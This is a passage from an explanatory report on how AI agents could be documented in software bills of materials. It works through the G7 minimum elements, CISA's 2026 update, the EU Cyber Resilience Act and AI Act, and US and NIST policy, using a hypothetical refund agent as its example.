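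The critics are probably right about how most organisations treat SBOMs today, but the files can still be useful. A company may go months without opening an SBOM and then need it urgently, as users of Agent Framework did in November. People also don't have to read the files if software checks them automatically. Participants in the government meeting wanted suppliers to send updates continuously so that software could keep looking for newly discovered problems, although they called this a dream for now.

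An agent's manifest would need that kind of checking even more than an SBOM does. An SBOM can go unread until someone reports a flaw in a library it lists, but no outside researcher will report that the retailer has given "svc-refunds" too much access.

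## Regulatory and procurement uses

Regulators and large buyers could refuse agents if the supplier doesn't document what authority the agent has, but none of the main European or American rules goes that far yet. From December 2027, the EU will require a machine-readable list of the components in software sold there, but the list doesn't have to cover permissions. The EU's AI Act requires more information about logging and human oversight for some AI systems, but suppliers can provide it in ordinary prose. The G7 countries have the most detailed official list of what an AI bill of materials should contain, but it is voluntary and has no element for an agent's memory or autonomy.

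### The G7's fifty elements

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, dated 12 May. Cybersecurity agencies from all seven countries wrote it with the European Commission. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) led the work with its Italian counterpart, building on BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

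The elements come on top of those in an ordinary SBOM. There are 50 of them, in seven groups that the G7 calls clusters:

| Cluster | Elements | What an author might enter for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the file, when, and with which program |
| System-level properties | 9 | The agent's components and how data moves between them |
| Models | 13 | The hosted model's name, version, producer and known limits |
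| Datasets | 10 | The origin, sensitivity and licence of the model's training data |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware needed to run the agent |
| Security properties | 4 | Encryption, access controls and security certificates |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Uptime and resistance to attack |

The G7 document creates no legal duties, but it may help buyers negotiate. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from the French agency ANSSI, describes the document's elements as what people can reasonably expect from an SBOM, so a supplier that refuses to provide them would have to explain why. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, suggests that the elements could also help companies meet some of their duties under the AI Act.

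Software can't do much with the list in its current form. The G7 describes the elements in prose and leaves out implementation details, so two suppliers could follow the list and still produce files that a program can't compare. For some elements, such as how the developer trained a model, the G7's example is a link to documentation, which a program could find but a person would still have to read.

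OpenRegTech's *G7 SBOM for AI* (2026) turns the elements into a machine-readable vocabulary. A public tender in Bonn, listed in Patterno's *Technical Implementation of an SBOM for AI (SBOM4AI)* (2026), is for a program that generates the SBOM files automatically.

### Where an agent's parts would go

The working group mentions agents as one kind of component an AI system can have, and three of its examples are particularly relevant to them:

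- "Tools used by the AI system" appear under infrastructure software.
- Protocols for communication between agents appear under data flow, along with the interfaces of outside services.
- Defences against prompt injection, including for agents based on language models, appear under security controls.

The retailer could therefore list "issue_refund" as infrastructure software. The element's other examples include firmware, package managers and runtime environments, and its description doesn't require suppliers to state what a tool can change or how much money it can move. The G7 may not have had this kind of tool in mind, since the cluster covers what is needed to deliver and run the system. One supplier might list every function its agent can call, while another might list only the programs that keep the agent running.

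The payment provider fits better under data flow, which covers the source and destination of information. That entry would let an auditor see that refund details leave the company. The €100 limit could go under security controls, which lists access controls as an example, but only as free text.

Memory has no element of its own. The retailer could list its store of customer notes as a database among the system's components, but the file would have no defined place to state how long the agent keeps the notes or whose words they can contain. The dataset cluster doesn't solve this because it covers data used during a model's life cycle, such as training and test data. There is also no element for the system prompt, the account an agent logs in with, or actions that need approval.

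A supplier could complete all 50 elements of the G7 list and still leave out facts that the refund agent's short CycloneDX file contains, including the account name and the 365-day retention period. But the list covers much more about the model and its training data than that file does, so a buyer would want both.

### Why the G7 left out autonomy

The working group considered an element for an AI system's level of autonomy or decision-making. It recognised that autonomy matters for cybersecurity and that the element might become more relevant as agents develop. It also saw that knowing how much a system can decide alone would help in estimating the damage an attacker could do by taking it over.

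The group nevertheless decided against a separate element. The only reason it hints at is that jurisdictions may address autonomy differently, including through safety requirements. The decision is understandable for a document that seven countries and the European Commission had to agree on. A label such as "high autonomy" could be mistaken for a legal classification, and SPDX's autonomy field shows that even a yes-or-no answer can easily be ambiguous.

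The G7 could have recorded useful facts without a common scale. "The agent can issue refunds of up to €100 without a person's approval" means the same in Berlin and Tokyo, whatever safety law applies. An element listing the actions an agent can take alone would have avoided the legal disagreement and given security teams what they need to estimate the damage from a takeover. The G7 describes its list as open to expansion, so a later edition could add this element.

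### The July 2026 minimum for all software

Two months after the G7 list, CISA and its partners published their updated minimum elements for SBOMs of every kind. The update has 17 data fields, ten of them new since 2021. Nine fields describe the SBOM itself, including its author, signature and timestamp, and eight describe each component, including its producer, version and hash.

The biggest change for buyers is that the new edition calls for an SBOM to list every component, however deep in the dependency chain. The 2021 edition called for only top-level dependencies, which are the packages a product uses directly. An SBOM can leave out files that aren't code, but it may include configuration files that affect security. A supplier could therefore list an agent's permission file and its hash, so that a customer could at least see when the permissions had changed.

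The update also calls for a new SBOM with each software version or update. This rule makes sense for a conventional program, but it would miss changes to an agent's account permissions, which don't involve a new software version.

Suppliers may change hosted software many times a day. CISA and its partners warn that sending an SBOM after every change could overwhelm both supplier and customer. They suggest that customers could instead fetch snapshots through an API, but leave any extra fields for hosted software to future work.

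The document creates no new requirements either. Its main use is in contracts, since it advises organisations to address details such as coverage, frequency and delivery explicitly in any agreement to supply SBOMs. It also advises accepting any widely used format that works with other tools, such as SPDX or CycloneDX. A buyer can treat an SBOM as incomplete if the supplier withholds essential information about a component.

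Smaller companies may need more practical help. On 22 October 2026, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published an advisory for them and for the organisations that look after open-source projects. It describes how to set up a process for producing and using SBOMs, what could threaten that process, and how to protect it. Someone who can alter an SBOM could hide a component from everyone who relies on the file.

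### The SBOM duty in the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act turns part of this guidance into law. It applies to hardware and software that people would normally connect to a device or network. The Act requires manufacturers to draw up "a software bill of materials in a commonly used and machine-readable format" that covers at least the product's top-level dependencies.

This is the clearest legal requirement for a machine-readable manifest, but its minimum is close to the American guidance of 2021, not that of 2026. Suppose a company sold an agent that used a harmless package, which in turn installed the malicious version of Agent Framework. The company could omit Agent Framework from its SBOM and still meet the minimum, so a customer who searched the SBOM for the malicious version would not find it.

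The European Commission can specify the SBOM's format and contents in more detail. iTeh Standards' *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* describes a draft European standard on vulnerability handling that covers the SBOM and again focuses on top-level dependencies. If the EU formally adopts such a standard for the Act, regulators will presume that a product following it meets the requirements it covers. Many manufacturers will probably do only what the standard requires.

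The Act's other security requirements are closer to what an auditor would want to know about an agent. Where a manufacturer's risk assessment shows that they apply, products must:

- prevent unauthorised access;
- process only the data they need for their purpose;
- record relevant activity, including access to data and changes to it, although users can opt out;
- let users permanently delete their data.

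These requirements would affect an agent's permissions, logs and memory. The manufacturer has to explain in its technical documentation how it meets them, but doesn't have to put the explanation in the SBOM or any other machine-readable file.

### Who gets to see the SBOM

The Act gives customers no right to the SBOM. Manufacturers don't have to publish it, and they have to say where users can find it only if they decide to share it with them. A buyer who wants the SBOM therefore has to negotiate for it.

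The national authorities that supervise products can demand the SBOM if they give reasons and need it to check compliance. They can also collect SBOMs for a whole category of products to study how much Europe depends on particular components, and share the results in anonymised form. Manufacturers must keep the technical documentation for at least ten years after they put the product on the market, or for as long as they support the product if that is longer.

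Manufacturers of most products can do their own conformity assessment, the official check that a product meets the Act's requirements. An SBOM could therefore satisfy the law for years without anyone outside the company opening it, which will do little to answer critics who call these files paperwork.

The Act sets stricter checks for products it lists as "important", including web browsers and general-purpose virtual assistants for smart homes, both of which can now be agents. Manufacturers can assess these products themselves if they follow approved standards, but otherwise they need an outside assessor. A product's core function decides whether it is on the list, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance that the Commission adopted in July. A browser with a built-in agent would probably qualify as a browser, while a shopping agent that can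 also open web pages might not.

### Hosted agents and new tools

The duty may not apply to many agents. According to Orrick, the Act covers software that a supplier provides for users to run on their own systems, but generally not software that they access remotely. An agent that customers use only through a website would probably not need an SBOM. The refund agent wouldn't either, because the retailer built it for its own use and doesn't sell it.

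An agent that users install on their laptops would be covered. So would any remote processing that the product needs to perform one of its functions, if the manufacturer designed that processing or had it designed under its responsibility. The manufacturer's own cloud service for storing the agent's memory would probably count. Another company's hosted model is a less clear case, even if the agent relies on it, because the manufacturer didn't develop the model. The Commission's guidance isn't legally binding, so courts may eventually have to settle such cases.

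Adding a tool to an agent could also have legal consequences. A software update counts as a "substantial modification" if it changes the product's intended purpose, significantly alters its cybersecurity risk or affects its compliance. The law treats the updated software as a new product that needs a new conformity assessment. Changing the tone of an agent's emails would be unlikely to qualify, but allowing it to make payments might well. The manufacturer could compare the manifests of the old and new versions and send any release that adds a high-risk tool to its lawyers.

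The guidance also treats variants with different components, settings or enabled functions as distinct products. A company that sold two versions of an agent, one with payments enabled and one without, might have to document both. It could use the same risk assessment for both only if the differences didn't affect security, which would be hard to argue when the difference is the ability to make payments.

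Companies that build on open-source software must choose it carefully. Orrick explains that a manufacturer doesn't become responsible for an open-source component's own compliance, but must make sure the component doesn't compromise the security of the finished product.

### What the AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest documentation duties on high-risk AI systems, which include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that screens job applications would normally be high-risk, but the refund agent probably wouldn't be.

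Three of the Act's duties for high-risk systems overlap with what a manifest can record:

| Duty | What the Act requires | What a manifest could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV) | A description of the system's design, software versions, data, testing, risks, human oversight and changes | Components and versions, datasets, test results and a history of changes |
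| Logging (Article 12) | A system that can automatically record events throughout its life | A list of the events that the system logs |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | A design that lets people understand the system, override its output and stop it | Approval rules and the emergency stop |

None of these articles requires a machine-readable manifest. The original wording, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 11 Technical documentation* (2024), says authorities must get the information "in a clear and comprehensive form", and a well-organised PDF would meet this requirement. Under the Act, the developer must finish the documentation before the system goes on the market or into use, and keep it up to date afterwards.

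Annex IV is broader than any of the bill-of-materials formats. It covers, among other things, how the system interacts with other software, how the developer used third-party models or tools, and why the developer made its main design choices. A manifest could list the recruitment agent's connection to an applicant database, but the developer would need prose to explain why it thought it acceptable for the agent to reject people. Hogan Lovells' *Technical documentation obligations for AI providers* adds that the documentation has to cover foreseeable unintended outcomes, which also need prose.

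Annex IV is also less precise than a manifest about tools and memory, since it has no separate heading for either. A developer should mention both when describing the system's architecture, but could do so without giving tool names, account rights or a retention period. An assessor would then have to ask for these details.

The logging duty requires the system to be able to record events, so a manifest entry is not enough. If a manifest stated that the recruitment agent logs every rejection but the agent logged only its errors, the entry would be no defence. A manifest entry shows even less about whether the oversight duty is met. Under the Act, overseers should be aware of the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, and a field reading "approval: required" doesn't show whether they are. An assessor would learn more by watching a recruiter use the system, or by checking how often recruiters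 reject its suggestions.

The documentation goes to national authorities and official assessment bodies, not to buyers. Companies that use a high-risk system get separate instructions, which must describe its limits and oversight measures. The instructions don't have to be structured data either.

An SBOM can help indirectly with the AI Act. If a high-risk AI system is also covered by the Cyber Resilience Act and meets that law's security requirements, which include drawing up an SBOM, regulators will treat it as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements too, provided that its official declaration of conformity demonstrates this. The AI Act's requirements on accuracy, logging and human oversight still apply separately.

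### When the European duties start

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them with an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports, came into force on 27 July, less than a week before the deadline. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives separate new dates for stand-alone systems and for those built into products. With the Cyber Resilience Act, the timetable is now:

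| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act rules on the bodies that assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment |
| 11 December 2027 | Most other Cyber Resilience Act duties, including the SBOM |
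| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices |

Two of the most important dates are now nine days apart, so a company that sells an installable recruitment agent could prepare for both laws together. It would be sensible to generate the component list once and use it in both sets of documents. ENISA's *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026), which examines how ready companies are, treats supply-chain transparency as a capability that the Cyber Resilience Act will make compulsory.

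### American federal purchasing

The US government has mostly tried to encourage SBOMs through its purchasing power. The 2021 executive order on cybersecurity called for guidance under which suppliers would give buyers an SBOM for each product. In 2022 the White House budget office, in memorandum M-22-18, told agencies to collect signed statements from their suppliers about secure development practices. The memorandum allowed agencies to ask for an SBOM too, but didn't require it.

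The budget office withdrew that memorandum in January 2026. Its replacement, M-26-05, leaves each agency to decide what assurance it needs according to its own risks. Agencies can still require an SBOM by contract, and they can ask more of a supplier whose agent makes payments than of one that sells a drawing program. Suppliers may therefore face different demands from different agencies, which was already one of their reasons for holding back.

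The Institute for Security and Technology quotes CISA's 2023 position that software bills of materials should capture AI models and their dependencies, including data. The institute also points to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which stresses documenting a system's data, design and outputs. That framework is voluntary and doesn't prescribe a file format.

The US Army went further on ordinary software in August 2024, when it adopted a policy of requiring SBOMs in new software contracts. For AI, the defence authorisation act for 2026 directs the Defense Department to develop security requirements for its suppliers, including protection against supply-chain risks such as poisoned data. An AI bill of materials could help a supplier show where a model and its data came from, but it would not show whether anyone had poisoned the data.

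### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST is also working on agents' access to other systems, which bills of materials cover least well. In February 2026 its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper proposes a project to demonstrate how organisations could identify agents, control what each one may access and trace actions to the people responsible for them.

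This would mean giving the refund agent its own identity. If three agents and a night-shift employee all used "svc-refunds", the retailer couldn't tell from the payment provider's records which of them had issued a refund. With separate identities, the retailer could limit each agent's rights and match every refund to a particular agent. The manifest could then name the refund agent's identity instead of a shared account.

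The concept paper imposes no requirements, but it covers systems that enforce access, so it may eventually do more to limit agents than another list of manifest fields would. A regulator could one day require companies to give each agent its own identity, even without an agreed manifest format.

### State laws and India's guidelines

American states have regulated the developers of the most powerful models instead of the companies that use agents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York will require similar frameworks from 1 January 2027 and incident reports within 72 hours. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028.

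A safety framework explains how a developer assesses and limits severe risks across its models. It can be useful background for a buyer choosing a model supplier, but it isn't an inventory and can't describe the tools or accounts that a customer later connects to the model. The retailer would be far too small to fall under these laws, and its model supplier's framework wouldn't mention the €100 limit. The Illinois audits are the closest to what a buyer might want, since an outsider has to check the developer's work, but they also cover the developer, not each agent built on its models.

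India's approach is closer to the G7's in that it sets out what a file should contain. CISA and its partners cite technical guidelines from CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, that cover bills of materials for software, cryptography, AI and hardware in one document. This suits agents because one system can include all four, and a buyer could request the bills together. A buyer who needs certainty should write the required contents into the contract.

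### Four uses that need different files

A company may use the same format for buying, conformity checks, incident response and liability, but it needs a different version of the file for each:

| Use | Question | Version that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | Is this agent acceptable, and on what conditions? | The one the supplier offers before the contract |
| Conformity check | Did the product meet the law when it went on sale? | The one that matches the product placed on the market |
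| Incident response | Was the faulty component or permission present? | The ones in force during the incident |
| Liability | Who promised what, and was it true? | The one the supplier gave the customer, with evidence of what the agent did |

A buyer can ask for information that no law requires. A retailer buying a refund agent from an outside supplier could use the contract to require the G7's elements, the agent's permitted tools, the rights it needs in each system, its approval rules and its memory settings. The contract could also require the supplier to give notice before adding a tool. These terms would be more useful than a general promise to provide "an AI bill of materials", which a supplier could satisfy with a list of models and libraries. The retailer would still have to document the rights it grants the agent.

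Since September, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Severe security incidents also require an early warning within 24 hours. A company that sold an installable agent containing the poisoned Agent Framework package would probably have had to report it.

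With an up-to-date SBOM, such a company could find the affected versions of its product in minutes and spend the rest of the 24 hours working out what had happened to its customers. However, the SBOM duty doesn't start until December 2027, 15 months after the reporting duty started. A manufacturer that waits until then to produce its first SBOM will need another way to search its products in time to meet the reporting deadlines.

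In a liability case, a manifest can help either side. If a supplier declared in its manifest that the payment tool blocks unapproved refunds above €100, and tests showed that it didn't, the customer would have a signed and dated false statement to show a court. If the manifest was accurate and the customer had raised the limit to €10,000, the supplier could use it to argue that the loss was the customer's fault. Both sides would need the old versions of the manifest and some evidence of how the agent was set up on the day of the loss.

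The EU's new product liability directive, which countries must put into national law by 9 December 2026, makes such records more important. It treats software as a product and lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if an injured person has a plausible claim. A manufacturer that refuses risks having the court presume that its product was defective. The directive covers harm to individuals, such as injury, damaged property and lost data, so the retailer couldn't use it to recover €5,000 in fraudulent refunds and would have to rely on its contract with the supplier.
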